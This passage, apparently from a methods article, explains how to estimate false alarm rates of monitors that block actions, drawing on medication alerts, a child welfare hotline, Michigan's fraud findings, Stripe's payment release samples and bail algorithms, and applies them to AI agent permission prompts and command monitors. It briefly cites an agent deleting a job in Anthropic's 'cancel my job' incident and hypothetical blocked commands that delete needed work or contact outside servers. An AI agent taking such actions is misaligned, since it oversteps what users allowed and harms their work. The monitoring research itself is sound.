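The clinicians appear to have chosen the reason deliberately, since even the person who used it most did so for only 39% of their overrides. They caught some plain mistakes in the software or the records. One patient's record of a heparin allergy listed salt water as an ingredient, so an order for potassium chloride in salt water set off an alert. Another patient's seafood allergy was recorded as an iodine allergy, which triggered a warning about the heart drug amiodarone.

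The result for drug interactions partly reflects a difference over what "inaccurate" means. The reviewers counted an interaction alert as accurate if the combination put the patient at any risk, however rare the harm. Most of these alerts concerned a disturbance of the heart's rhythm, and the researchers suggest that clinicians may have discounted the danger because intensive care patients are under close observation. A clinician who meant "I don't need this warning" would then have chosen a label that meant "this warning is wrong". (These 15 cases are also the source of the 0% at the bottom of the range that Poly and colleagues give for appropriate interaction overrides, so that figure should not be taken as typical.)

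Even if all 268 labels had been correct, the other 26,233 overrides would still have had no label. Only 22 of the 493 clinicians who overrode alerts ever used the reason, and 19 of those 22 were residents (doctors still in training). The labelled cases are therefore useful for finding faults in the software, but they are a poor basis for estimating the false alarm share.

Prescribers' stated reasons often fail to justify their overrides. Cho and colleagues analysed the reasons given for 250 overrides of kidney alerts. Prescribers selected the most common reason, "patient has tolerated this drug in the past", for 180 of them, but reviewers found only 32% of those overrides appropriate. The figure was 40% for "new evidence supports therapy of this type" and 15% for "other". A drug that a patient tolerated in the past may be dangerous if their kidney function has since declined.

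Typed comments may be more informative than menu choices. In *Cranky comments*, Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2018) tried to find faulty alerts from what users wrote when overriding them. They examined 120 alert rules with at least ten comments each, and classed 62 as broken and 13 as improvable. They ranked the rules automatically in three ways and scored each ranking on a scale where 0.5 is no better than random and 1 is perfect. Ranking by the frequency of comments scored 0.487, a search for irritable words scored 0.723, and a simple statistical classifier trained on the comments scored 0.738.

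So the content of the complaints was a better guide than their number. But the test in *Cranky comments* was not fully independent, because the researchers had also used comments to decide which rules were broken. And they graded rules, which is easier than deciding whether each alert was warranted.

### When overrides are informative

Doctors and other experts often know things that a monitor does not, so their overrides probably carry some information. The best evidence of this comes from a software fault at a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied how staff there decided which calls about possible abuse or neglect to investigate. A statistical tool gave each call a risk score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk that a child would be removed from home was high enough, the software marked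 the call for mandatory investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

Because of the fault, the tool used incorrect data for some calls and mistakenly gave some of them a mandatory flag. Staff followed 66% of all mandatory flags but only 57% of the mistaken ones. They therefore overrode 34% of flags overall and 43% of the mistaken ones, so *b* was greater than *a*.

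An override was only weak evidence that a flag was mistaken. If 20% of all flags had been mistaken, about 25% of the overridden flags would have been. "Mistaken" here means only that the tool would have calculated a lower score from correct data, so some of the families with mistaken flags may have needed a visit anyway.

Staff were better at noticing when the tool had underestimated a risk. Among calls with displayed scores of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. More than half of the investigations in the underestimated group led the agency to provide services, compared with 15% in the other group. This is good evidence that staff used judgement independent of the tool, but it concerns risks the tool had underestimated, not interventions it had made.

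De-Arteaga and colleagues thought several conditions had helped, although they could not test them separately. Staff heard the details of the call and could look up the family's records, which were correct even where the tool's inputs were wrong. Staff had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Someone who sees only the monitor's warning and has two seconds to respond has none of these advantages.

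The Seoul data contain a similar signal if re-entered orders are counted as overrides instead of acceptances. Doctors then overrode 15 of the 28 relevant alerts (54%) and 340 of the 354 irrelevant ones (96%). Putting these figures into the equation, 7.3% × 54% + 92.7% × 96%, gives the sample's override rate of 92.9%. The doctors could evidently tell the two kinds of alert apart to some extent, although this was not visible in the raw log.

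In that sample, an acceptance was more informative than an override about whether an alert was relevant. Of the overridden alerts, 96% were irrelevant, barely above the 93% for all alerts. Of the 27 accepted alerts (counting six undecidable responses as acceptances), 13 were relevant, or 48%, compared with 7% of all alerts. When nearly all alerts are false, doctors can be expected to override most of them, so genuine acceptances are unusual.

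A very high override rate can therefore be evidence of a poor alert, provided that something limits how often people override warranted ones. Let *A* be the highest plausible value of *a*. Even if people override every false alarm, *r* can't exceed *pA* + (1 − *p*), and rearranging gives

false alarm share ≥ (*r* − *A*) / (1 − *A*).

The table shows the lowest possible false alarm share for several override rates.

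| Override rate | If people override at most 50% of warranted interventions | At most 80% | At most 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | no limit | no limit |
| 90% | 80% | 50% | no limit |
| 97% | 94% | 85% | 70% |
| 99% | 98% | 95% | 90% |

If people override 99% of alerts, most alerts are false even if people miss nine dangers in ten. If they override 90%, whether most are false depends on how attentive they are. The 97% approval rate for permission prompts in Claude Code lies between these cases. If users refuse at least half of the commands they should refuse, then at least 94% of the prompts were unnecessary. If they refuse only one in ten, that minimum falls to 70%, and if they refuse one in fifty, there is no useful minimum.

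The assumption about *a* can easily be wrong, even when the people overriding the alerts are trained professionals. The frequent overriders of kidney alerts had an override rate of 95%. An evaluator who assumed that they dismissed at most half of the warranted alerts would conclude that at least 90% of their alerts were false. Based on the reviewers' judgements of the overrides, the false alarm share was only about 27% to 32%, which means these prescribers dismissed at least 93% of the warranted alerts.

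Alert fatigue makes this mistake more likely because it raises *a*. If false alarms caused the fatigue, both raise the override rate, and the evaluator cannot tell how much each contributes.

A high override rate is still a good reason to examine an alert, as Al Wahsh and colleagues did at the Mayo Clinic. One alert asked nurses to request a suicide assessment, and staff took no action on 98% of the 141,431 times it appeared. The hospital's expert panel found that it responded to diagnoses such as depression on a patient's long-term problem list instead of the reason for admission. The alert also had no button for requesting the assessment, so nurses could not easily act on it even when it was justified. The hospital could reasonably redesign such an alert, but the 98% override rate does not mean that 98% of the patients were safe.

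An alert can improve care even if doctors often override it. Doctors overrode 59.6% of the blood pressure alerts for kidney patients. In a randomised trial of these alerts, the software showed them to some doctors and recorded them silently for others. According to *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, patients received a recommended treatment or test in 49.9% of cases where doctors saw the alerts and 34.6% where they did not. Blood pressure also improved more in the first group. Some doctors probably dismissed the alert when it interrupted the start of a visit and followed its advice later, so an override does not necessarily mean that the doctor rejected the advice. The trial doesn't show that each alert was warranted.

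### Low override rates and deference

A low override rate is ambiguous in the same way. If people override 5% of 1,000 interventions, the monitor may have raised 50 false alarms, all of which they overrode (*p* = 0.95, *a* = 0, *b* = 1). It may instead have raised 900 false alarms, of which people overrode 45, along with 5 of the 100 warranted interventions (*p* = 0.1, *a* = *b* = 0.05). In the second case, people gave up 855 harmless actions because of false alarms.

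Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine despite evidence that it is wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues review research that links it to difficult tasks and time pressure, and suggests that people resist it better when they are accountable to others. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to disregard a tool after seeing it make mistakes. A monitor could therefore have a low override rate in a busy office and a high one among people who remember its last failure, even if its false alarm share is the same in both places.

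An evaluator can put an upper limit on the false alarm share if people reliably override at least a share *B* of false alarms. That limit is *r*/*B*, where *r* is the override rate. With an override rate of 5%, the limit is 5.6% if people override at least 90% of false alarms, and 12% if they override at least 43%, the share of mistaken flags that the hotline staff overrode. If they might override as few as 5%, the false alarm share could be as high as 100%.

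The hotline staff were experienced and had good information, yet they followed most of the mistaken flags. Having to get a supervisor's approval may have contributed, because it made declining a call more work than accepting it. Any organisation can lower its override rate by making overrides harder, without making its interventions more accurate.

Limited resources can also keep response rates steady while people's decisions change. The hotline investigated about 45% of calls both before and after it introduced the tool, probably because it investigated as many families as its resources allowed. But the mix of families it investigated changed. Among those whose correct score called for a mandatory flag, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

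Doctors can also accept an alert by accident. The blood pressure alert came with a drug order already selected, and the researchers found four cases in which a doctor seemed to have signed the order by mistake. One patient wrote to ask why the visit summary listed a drug they had never taken, and the doctor replied that there had probably been a misunderstanding. That order would have been logged as an acceptance and counted in the alert's favour.

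Deference to the tool may also grow as staff change. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that the hotline workers had worked without the tool, and they ask whether people hired after its introduction would question it as readily. If newer staff caught fewer mistaken flags, the override rate would fall year by year, and managers who judged the tool by that rate would think it was improving.

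## Reviewing a sample against an independent standard

The most direct way to find out how many interventions were warranted is to have qualified people judge a sample of them. Hospitals have long done this with medication alerts, usually by asking pharmacists or doctors to read the patients' records. The work is slow, so a review covers a few hundred cases out of thousands or millions. Its value depends on how the evaluator chooses those cases and on the standard the reviewers apply.

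### The procedure

The evaluator first writes separate criteria for each type of intervention. In all 23 studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, evaluators did this using guidelines, earlier research and clinicians' experience.

A pilot helps to make the criteria workable, but its cases should not count towards the result. In Riyadh, Alsaidan and colleagues developed their criteria on a pilot sample of 100 alerts and judged 59% of the overrides appropriate. In the main study, they judged 79% appropriate. The gap is too wide to be due to chance, and adjusting for the different mix of alert types widens it. The reviewers' standard most likely changed while they were developing it.

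Next, the evaluator lists every intervention in a chosen period and draws a random sample from each type. Without this stratification, the sample may contain few or no interventions of the rare types. For example, a simple random sample of 300 overrides from Riyadh would contain about 238 duplicate-drug alerts and perhaps one drug-allergy alert.

Reviewers should then judge each case without seeing the monitor's reasons or the user's response. This is difficult with alerts, because a reviewer can't say whether a warning was useful without reading it. One solution is to show the order alone, ask whether anyone should have questioned it and why, and only then show the alert. Including some actions that the monitor allowed also helps, because reviewers then can't assume that every case was flagged. Medical studies often skip this blinding. According to Poly and colleagues, reviewers typically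 judged an override by whether the doctor's stated reason was acceptable, so the label depended partly on the doctor whose behaviour it was meant to check.

Two people judge every case separately, and the evaluator keeps their original answers. The two reviewers then discuss the cases they disagree on and take any they can't resolve to a third person.

Re-examining only the cases where a reviewer disagreed with the monitor is a mistake. Suppose 160 of 200 interventions were false alarms, and a reviewer mislabels a tenth of each group. The reviewer will label 148 interventions, or 74%, as false alarms, and 144 of those labels will be correct. If a perfect second reviewer checks only those 148, the count falls to 144, or 72%, which is further from the true 80%. The second reviewer corrects the 4 errors that counted against the monitor but never sees the 16 that favoured it. This practice is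 known as discrepant resolution, and the FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests*, written for makers of medical tests, has an appendix on its problems.

Finally, the evaluator weights the results back to the whole. Alsaidan and colleagues sampled most alert types in nearly equal numbers, although the types differed enormously in frequency:

| Alert type | All overrides | Overrides reviewed | Judged appropriate |
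|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate drug | 3,362,733 | 37 | 32 |
| Dose range | 480,898 | 36 | 32 |
| Drug interaction | 310,096 | 37 | 31 |
| All other types | 78,016 | 197 | 149 |

The published 79% is 244 divided by 307. But 197 of those 307 cases came from types that made up less than 2% of overrides. If each type counts in proportion to its real frequency, the share of appropriate overrides rises to about 86%. The margin of error also doubles, from about ±4.5 percentage points to about ±9, because the estimate then depends mainly on 37 duplicate-drug alerts. An evaluator who wants one overall figure should review more cases of the common types.

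### Judging the alert and the response separately

The review should produce two judgements per case, one of the intervention and one of what the person did about it. Allison McCoy and colleagues proposed a framework for this in 2012, which sorts cases into four cells:

| | Response appropriate | Response inappropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Alert appropriate | Success | Provider non-adherence |
| Alert inappropriate | Justifiable override | Unintended adverse consequence |

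Park and colleagues sorted their 382 Seoul alerts in this way, with an extra column for responses they could not judge. Several rates follow from the counts given in the opening section:

| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm share (McCoy's "false positive alert rate") | (340 + 8 + 6) / 382 | 92.7% |
| Override rate | (15 + 340) / 382 | 92.9% |
| Appropriate responses | (13 + 340) / 382 | 92.4% |
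| Non-adherence, out of all alerts | 15 / 382 | 3.9% |
| Non-adherence, out of appropriate alerts | 15 / 28 | 54% |

The last two rows describe the same 15 cases. Doctors wrongly dismissed more than half of the alerts that deserved attention, although the 3.9% figure makes non-adherence look minor.

The framework has no separate cell for cases in which a doctor rightly overrides a valid alert. These cases would count as successes, and the formula for the override rate would leave them out. Reviewers should therefore record what the person did as a third item.

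McCoy and colleagues tested the framework on the kidney-injury alerts mentioned earlier, 20% of which were false alarms. HealthExec reports that doctors at first overrode 82% of the alerts, but the reviewers considered 17% of the responses inappropriate. Doctors had changed or stopped 47% of the drugs within 24 hours, so they probably dismissed many correct alerts and acted on the problems later.

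### Agreement between reviewers

Studies usually report how often the two reviewers agreed, along with kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

McCoy's reviewers agreed on 85% of the alerts and 78% of the responses. If each reviewer called 80% of the alerts appropriate, they would have agreed on 68% by chance (0.8² + 0.2²), so kappa would be (0.85 − 0.68) / 0.32, or about 0.53. If each called 83% of the responses appropriate, chance agreement would be 72% and kappa only about 0.22. By these estimates, the reviewers agreed much more often than chance on the alerts but only slightly more often on the responses.

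Kappa can also look poor when reviewers rarely disagree. In Seoul, where nearly all the alerts were irrelevant, a kappa of 0.47 corresponds to agreement on about 93% of cases. But the share of cases on which reviewers disagreed, about 7%, was as large as the share of alerts that were relevant. An evaluator should report both kappa and percent agreement.

Reviewers can agree closely and still be wrong if they follow the same mistaken rule. In the two outpatient studies of kidney alerts compared earlier, reviewers judged 29% and 12% of overrides appropriate, yet Poly and colleagues list excellent agreement within each team, with kappas of 0.93 and 0.89. Sampling may explain part of the gap, but a reader couldn't have inferred from either kappa that another careful team's result would differ by more than a factor of two.

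### Hindsight, shared policy and incomplete records

Reviewers normally work weeks or months after the event, from records that show the outcome, so an alert looks needless if the patient stayed well and obviously right if the patient collapsed. The review should judge the intervention by what was known at the time, so the evaluator should cut off the record at the moment of the intervention. For an AI agent, that means showing the transcript only up to the blocked command. In Anthropic's "cancel my job" incident, a reviewer who learned that the agent had picked the right job might wrongly call the block a false alarm.

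Reviewers may also share the monitor's policy. At the Riyadh hospitals, clinical pharmacists had adapted many of the alert rules to local practice, and clinical pharmacists reviewed the alerts. They found that all 40 egg-allergy alerts in the sample had appeared when they should, but that doctors had been right to override 38 of them. A review that only checked alerts against the rules would have reported no false alarms of this type. At least one reviewer should come from outside the group that writes the rules. An AI model that reviews another model's decisions can have the same problem if both work from the same policy.

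Reviewers cannot judge every case. The Seoul software had no prompt for doctors to explain why they ignored an alert, so the reviewers could not judge six responses. In Riyadh, the researchers could not open the records for 8 of the 100 pilot alerts. They left these out and reported that 54 of the remaining 92 overrides (59%) were appropriate. Depending on the missing eight, the figure for all 100 could be from 54% to 62%. Reporting that range is more honest than reporting only the single number, particularly if difficult cases are more likely to have incomplete records.

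### Checking the standard against later injuries

One way to test a review standard is to check whether decisions judged wrong under it are followed by worse outcomes. Poly and colleagues examined 23 studies, five of which looked for injuries caused by the drugs. All five found more injuries after overrides that reviewers had judged inappropriate.

The 2016–2017 intensive-care study is the most informative of these. Two pharmacists used criteria fixed in advance to judge whether 2,448 overrides were appropriate. Two reviewers who did not know those judgements then decided whether the drug had injured the patient. Adverse events were about six times as frequent after inappropriate overrides as after appropriate ones.

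This is good evidence that the pharmacists could recognise dangerous situations, but there were only 56 events, and the reviewers considered just four of them definite. Most of the serious ones were QT prolongation, a change in the heart's electrical rhythm. The study counted any reading above 500 milliseconds as an adverse event, and the criteria for an appropriate override also took account of the patient's earlier reading. A patient whose reading was already high was therefore more likely to have both an override judged inappropriate and an adverse event, whatever the doctor did.

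An earlier study of intensive care covered more than 47,000 overridden alerts and identified even fewer adverse events, only seven, according to *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (2017), a summary on the American patient-safety website AHRQ PSNet. Adverse events were more likely after mistaken overrides, but seven are too few to say how much more likely.

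Even in the larger study, about five in six inappropriate overrides led to no recorded event, so the absence of an injury is weak evidence that an alert was false.

### Reviewing only the appeals

Organisations often have reviews already, but only of cases that someone appealed. Suppose a monitor places 1,000 holds, people appeal 100 of them, and careful reviewers overturn 60. If a share *x* of the other 900 holds were also wrong, the false alarm share is

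(60 + 900*x*) / 1,000.

The false alarm share is 15% if a tenth of the unappealed holds were wrong, and 69% if seven tenths were. The appeals alone show only that it is between 6% and 96%.

Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. It arises when only some patients who take a new test also get the definitive one. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (de Groot et al., 2011) explains that the estimated share of positive results that are correct is unbiased if the choice of whom to verify depends only on the test result, but not if the choice also depends on other information about the patient. Appeals fall into the second case because people decide whether to appeal using facts the monitor lacks, such as whether they did what they were flagged for. Their decision also depends on how much time they have and whether they understand the notice.

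Catalog of Bias' *Verification bias* recommends applying the definitive test to a random sample. In the example, the operator could review 100 of the 900 unappealed holds. If 30 of those were wrong, about 270 of the 900 would be wrong. The false alarm share would then be 33%, with a margin of about eight points either way, which would reduce the range from 90 points to 16.

### Michigan's fraud findings

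From October 2013 to August 2015, a computer system called MiDAS in the US state of Michigan identified people as having fraudulently claimed unemployment benefits. These findings led to penalties for past claims instead of stopping an action, but the problem of estimating how many were wrong is the same.

The state later reviewed the findings that nobody had appealed. The results appear in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017):

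| How the agency reached the finding | Cases reviewed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

In total, the state reversed about 44,000 of the 62,784 findings, or 70%, according to WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017). Another 4,955 cases had already gone through appeals. The share of all findings that were wrong would be 65% if every appeal had failed and 72% if every appeal had succeeded. This range is narrow because the state reviewed all the unappealed cases.

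An evaluator who had only the appeals would have seen 7% of the cases and might have underestimated the error rate. In the year to September 2016, judges reversed or modified 41% of the agency's decisions they reviewed. That figure covers other kinds of decision and mostly a later period, so it isn't directly comparable, but it suggests that the reversal rate on appeal can be much lower than the error rate among people who never appeal.

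Partial reviews found very different error rates. In January 2017, the Associated Press (2017) reported a 93% error rate in cases the computer had decided alone, based on a review that had covered 22,427 of about 53,600 cases. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reported that by May the state was working through about 28,000 remaining cases and had reversed 47.5% of those reviewed that year. Neither batch was a random sample of all the cases, so neither percentage was a good estimate of the final 70%.

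The human investigators' lower reversal rate doesn't show that they prevented half of the errors. The computer referred only some cases to them, and those may have been stronger from the start. The state was also reviewing its own decisions, under public pressure to correct them.

The 70% means different things under different criteria. In most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to defraud anyone. These findings were warranted if the criterion is overpayment, but they were false alarms if it is fraud, which is what the state had accused people of. The agency also noted that appeal hearings often bring out facts it did not have before. A decision reversed because of new facts may still have been reasonable on the information available when it was made.

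### How many cases to review

If reviewers find 170 false alarms in a random sample of 200 blocks, the estimated false alarm share is 85%. The usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(*s*(1 − *s*) / *n*),

where *s* is the estimated share and *n* the number of cases reviewed. Here it comes to 1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 / 200), or about five percentage points, so the false alarm share is probably between 80% and 90%.

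Halving the margin takes four times as many cases, so 800 blocks would give a margin of about 2.5 points. For planning, the safest assumption is a share of 50%, which gives the widest margin. A margin of ten points then requires 96 cases, and a margin of five points requires 384. The size of the log hardly matters unless the sample is a large fraction of it, so 384 cases are enough for a log of ten thousand blocks or ten million.

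The formula assumes the cases are independent. Some of the 49,910 people in Michigan's cases had several cases each, and whatever made one finding against a person wrong may have made the others wrong too. Likewise, ten blocks from one session of an AI agent may all have the same cause. An evaluator can sample people or sessions first, then take one case from each and weight it by the number of cases that person or session had.

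The formula also fails when reviewers find no cases of a particular kind, because it gives a margin of zero. Suppose they examine *n* alerts and the true share of warranted alerts is *u*. The chance of finding no warranted alerts is then (1 − *u*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *u* gives about 3/*n*, the highest share still reasonably compatible with finding none. If none of 300 alerts was warranted, up to 1% of all such alerts could still be. For the Mayo Clinic reminder that appeared 303,166 times in six months, 1% would be about 3,000 useful reminders, so a manager might want a larger sample before switching off such an alert.

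### From the false alarm share to the false alarm rate

Reviewing only the interventions gives the false alarm share. Calculating the false alarm rate also requires the number of harmless actions that the monitor allowed. The log contains the total number of allowed actions, but someone has to estimate how many of them were harmful.

The monitor from the opening example made 559 interventions and allowed 99,441 actions. Suppose reviewers examine 200 random interventions and 1,000 random allowed actions, and find 143 false alarms among the interventions and nothing harmful among the allowed actions. The sample contains over a third of the interventions but only about 1% of the allowed actions, so dividing the 143 false alarms by the 1,143 harmless actions in the sample would give a false alarm rate of 12.5%, which is too high.

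A correction that Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published in 1983 deals with this by scaling each group back to its real size. If 71.5% of the 559 interventions were false alarms, then about 400 of them stopped harmless actions. Dividing 400 by the total of 99,841 harmless actions (400 stopped and 99,441 allowed) gives a false alarm rate of 0.40%, with a range of about 0.37% to 0.44%. When harm is rare, multiplying the share of interventions that are false alarms by the share of actions that the monitor stops gives almost the same answer.

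The number of harmful actions the monitor missed hardly affects the estimate. By the 3/*n* rule, up to 0.3% of the allowed actions, or about 298, could have been harmful, and excluding them would remove only that many from a denominator of nearly 100,000.

The same uncertainty makes it almost impossible to say what share of harmful actions the monitor catches. It stopped about 159, so the share could be anywhere from 35%, if it missed 298, to 100%, if it missed none. Catalog of Bias advises caution with statistical corrections for verification bias and cites a simulation study that found them inadequate when there are few misses (false negatives). If the monitor missed 40 harmful actions, as in the opening example, reviewers would have to read about 2,500 allowed actions, on average, to find each one.

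## Letting some stopped actions through to see what happens

Reviewers can only estimate what a stopped action would have done. An operator who can tolerate some harm can find out more directly by letting a few randomly chosen stopped actions go ahead and recording what happens. These actions form a release sample.

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) named the problem that a release sample solves. Labels are selective when a decision determines whether anyone sees the outcome. In bail hearings, for example, a court learns whether a defendant would miss a court date only if the judge releases that defendant. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues had this problem when they compared judges with an algorithm in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017), because they had crime outcomes only for the defendants whom judges had released.

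A monitor's log lacks outcomes only for the actions the monitor stopped. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls a similar problem when testing a lending model on the past decisions of human loan officers. Repayment records showed whether the model would have been right to refuse loans that officers had approved, but there were no records for loans that officers had refused and the model would have approved. Similarly, a monitor's log can show how many false alarms a stricter threshold would add, but not how many the present threshold causes or how many a looser one would avoid.

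### Stripe's 5% example

In a 2018 talk, *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Michael Manapat of Stripe explained how a payments company can learn what would have happened to the payments it blocks. The fraud model scores each payment, and the company blocks those that score above 50, except for a random 5% that it lets through to see whether the cardholders dispute them. Each released payment represents 20 that scored above 50, so it gets a weight of 20.

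Manapat illustrated this with a million invented payments:

| | Score below 50, all allowed | Score above 50, released | Score above 50, estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 890,000 | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Fraudulent | 10,000 | 4,000 | 80,000 |
| Total | 900,000 | 5,000 | 100,000 |

The false alarm share is 1,000 / 5,000, or 20%. No weights are needed here because the released payments are a random sample of those the model would have blocked. The false alarm rate combines payments from both sides of the threshold, so its counts must be weighted. It is 20,000 / (890,000 + 20,000), or about 2.2%. In the same table, the model catches 80,000 of 90,000 frauds, or 89%.

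Releasing 5,000 payments reduces the margin of error on the false alarm share to about one percentage point, but it lets through 4,000 frauds. If a margin of five points were enough, the company could release about 250 payments, letting through about 200 frauds. Stripe had another reason to release more, because it also used the released payments to train new models. Manapat reports that a model the company trained a year after its first one, by the same method, performed much worse. Manapat attributes this mainly to the first model's blocks, which had removed much of the fraud from the new training data.

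Fraud makes up 9% of the payments in this example, about 90 times the share that Stripe reports. At Stripe's rate, a million payments would produce roughly 2,000 blocks. Releasing 5% of them would yield 100 payments and a margin of error of up to ten percentage points, so a small operator has to release a larger fraction or collect data for longer.

The evaluator also has to wait for the disputes, and Manapat allowed about 60 days. If the company in the example counted when only half the disputes had arrived, 2,000 of the 4,000 frauds would still look legitimate and the false alarm share would appear to be 60%. Some cardholders never notice the fraud, so even the final figure is probably a little too high.

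### Releasing more payments near the threshold

Giving every blocked payment the same 5% chance of release is wasteful, because a payment that scores 100 is almost certainly fraudulent, and releasing it costs money and reveals little. A payment that scores 51 could easily be legitimate. Manapat therefore recommends a release probability that falls as the score rises. For every payment, the software records the score, the release probability, what the model would have done and what the company did. The evaluator then weights each allowed payment by one divided by its probability of being allowed, a method called inverse-probability weighting. A released payment that had a 10% chance of release gets a weight of 10, and one that scored below the threshold gets a weight of 1.

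Suppose the company in the example releases 10% of payments that score from 50 to 70 and 1% of those that score higher:

| Score | Payments | Released | Legitimate among released | Weight | Estimated false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 70 | 40,000 | 4,000 | 1,800 | 10 | 18,000 |
| Above 70 | 60,000 | 600 | 20 | 100 | 2,000 |
| Total | 100,000 | 4,600 | 1,820 | | 20,000 |

The estimated false alarm share is again 20%, with a margin of error of about one percentage point, but the company lets through 2,780 frauds instead of 4,000. An evaluator who forgot the weights would divide 1,820 by 4,600 and report 40%.

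Manapat imagines a merchant who asks what would happen if Stripe raised the threshold to 70, because good customers keep getting blocked. The evaluator can answer using the same data. In this example, false alarms would fall from 20,000 to 2,000, and the false alarm rate from 2.2% to 0.2%, but the model would miss another 22,000 frauds and catch only 64% of the total. The evaluator can also test other thresholds or new models on the same release sample without another experiment.

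Large weights make the estimate unstable. When Stripe plotted its model's accuracy over a rolling 90-day window, the line jumped whenever a released payment with one of the highest scores entered or left the window. The company had been releasing perhaps one in 10,000 of these payments, so each had a weight of 10,000. In the example, a single legitimate payment with that weight would raise the estimated number of false alarms from 20,000 to 30,000.

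Because the usual formula for the margin of error does not allow for unequal weights, Manapat suggests bootstrapping. The evaluator draws rows at random from the table of allowed payments, with replacement, until the new table is as long as the original, then recalculates the rate. After a thousand repetitions, the spread of the results shows how precise the estimate is. However, the spread will be too narrow if the original table contains none of the rare payments with very large weights.

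Weighting cannot correct for payments that have no chance of being released. If the company released none of the 10,000 payments with the highest scores, anywhere from none to all of them could be false alarms, and the false alarm share would be uncertain by ten percentage points no matter how many other payments the company released.

### Retries and changing populations

The calculation assumes that the released events are independent, but a thief whose card fails will often try again. If the company draws a new random number for each attempt, a thief who tries ten times has a 40% chance of getting at least one payment through. The release then costs far more than the company planned, and a weight of 20 is wrong for a session that had a 40% chance of release. Manapat's solution is to draw once for the whole checkout session and release every payment in it or none. Coding agents also retry,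 so an operator should draw once per task.

Manapat wanted the release sample to approximate the payments Stripe would see if it blocked nothing. It cannot do this exactly, because a monitor also affects who tries to pay. An honest customer who gave up on a shop last year after two declined payments is missing from this year's release sample, and so is a thief who moved to an easier target. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies models that both determine whose outcomes are visible and change the population they score. The sample gives the false alarm rate among people who still try to pay, which is usually the rate an operator wants, but it would poorly predict what would happen if the operator switched the monitor off.

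Someone also has to bear the harm caused by the actions let through. Manapat suggests a fixed budget, such as deliberately accepting up to $10,000 of fraud losses a month. This works for payments because the losses are small, countable and refundable. A hospital could not justify withholding a warning about a potentially fatal drug to improve an estimate, and few users would accept a 5% chance that a coding agent's most destructive commands run.

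### Substitutes for release

The simplest substitute is to run the monitor silently before letting it stop anything. It records which actions it would have stopped, so every action has an outcome and the evaluator can fill in all four cells of the table of outcomes. This causes no more harm than having no monitor. Stripe was in this position when it tested its first model, because no earlier model had been blocking payments.

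A silent run has to happen before any monitor goes live. Otherwise, the operator has to switch the monitor off for some users, as in the blood pressure trial, where the software recorded alerts without showing them. If a new version runs silently behind a live monitor, the evaluator sees outcomes only for actions that the live monitor allows, which is the same problem as D'Amour's lending problem. The results also become outdated, and Manapat's validation data was already two months old when the model went live.

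An operator can often run an AI agent's blocked command in an isolated copy of the user's files, with no outside connection, and then check what changed. Suppose an evaluator does this with 200 blocked commands and finds that 150 are harmless, 30 delete work the user needed, and 20 try to contact an outside server. The evaluator can't tell from the copy what the last 20 would have done, so the false alarm share is between 75% (if all 20 were harmful) and 85% (if all 20 were harmless).

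The copy shows the effects of a command, but not whether the user wanted them. In Anthropic's "cancel my job" incident, it would have shown that the agent deleted a job, but someone would still have had to find out whose job it was. This method is therefore better at showing whether a command was harmful than whether the agent had permission.

Delayed release reduces the harm from letting stopped actions through. A bank could hold a suspicious transfer for a day, ask the account holder about it, and send it if nobody objects. A coding tool could carry out a deletion but keep the files for 30 days, and count the deletion as harmful if the user restores them. But the delay can change the outcome, because an honest buyer may go elsewhere and a thief may give up. The evaluator then learns only about the people who waited.

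### Comparing two monitors

An operator who can't let any stopped actions through can still find out which of two monitors raises more false alarms. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues proved in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024, published in *PNAS* in 2025) that the difference between two monitors' false alarm rates can be measured even when the individual rates can't be.

Suppose an operator randomly sends 100,000 actions to an old monitor and another 100,000 to a new one. The operator later finds from the outcomes that the old monitor allowed 99,401 harmless actions and the new one 99,601. Because the assignment was random, both must have received about the same number of harmless actions, so the new monitor stopped about 200 fewer of them, give or take 60. The operator knows only this difference, not how many false alarms each monitor raised. The old monitor might have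 raised 399 and the new one 199, or 250 and 50.

The method requires that the choice of monitor affect outcomes only through the decision to stop or allow an action. If one monitor also showed users a message that made them more careful, the comparison would be wrong. The operator must also be able to tell which allowed actions were harmful.

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge saw an algorithm's recommendation in a randomly chosen half of the cases. A false positive here means the judge required cash bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it. Seeing the recommendation did not measurably reduce the judge's errors.

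Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked how the algorithm would have done alone, although it never decided a case. Among the 943 cases in which the judge did not see the recommendation, the algorithm would have required cash bail from 195 people whom the judge released without bail, and would have released 89 people without bail when the judge required it. Only the 195 had known outcomes. If more than 89 of them stayed out of trouble, the algorithm must have had more false positives than the judge, even if all 89 of the others would have stayed out of trouble too. Using a more refined version of this reasoning, they found that the algorithm tended to produce more false positives.

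The calculation works well when the candidate is stricter than the current system, as this algorithm was. According to D'Amour, the width of the range depends on the share of cases that the live system stopped and the candidate would have allowed. An operator who wants to replace an overcautious monitor with a more permissive one has many such cases, so the range will be wide.

### Comparing reviewers of different strictness

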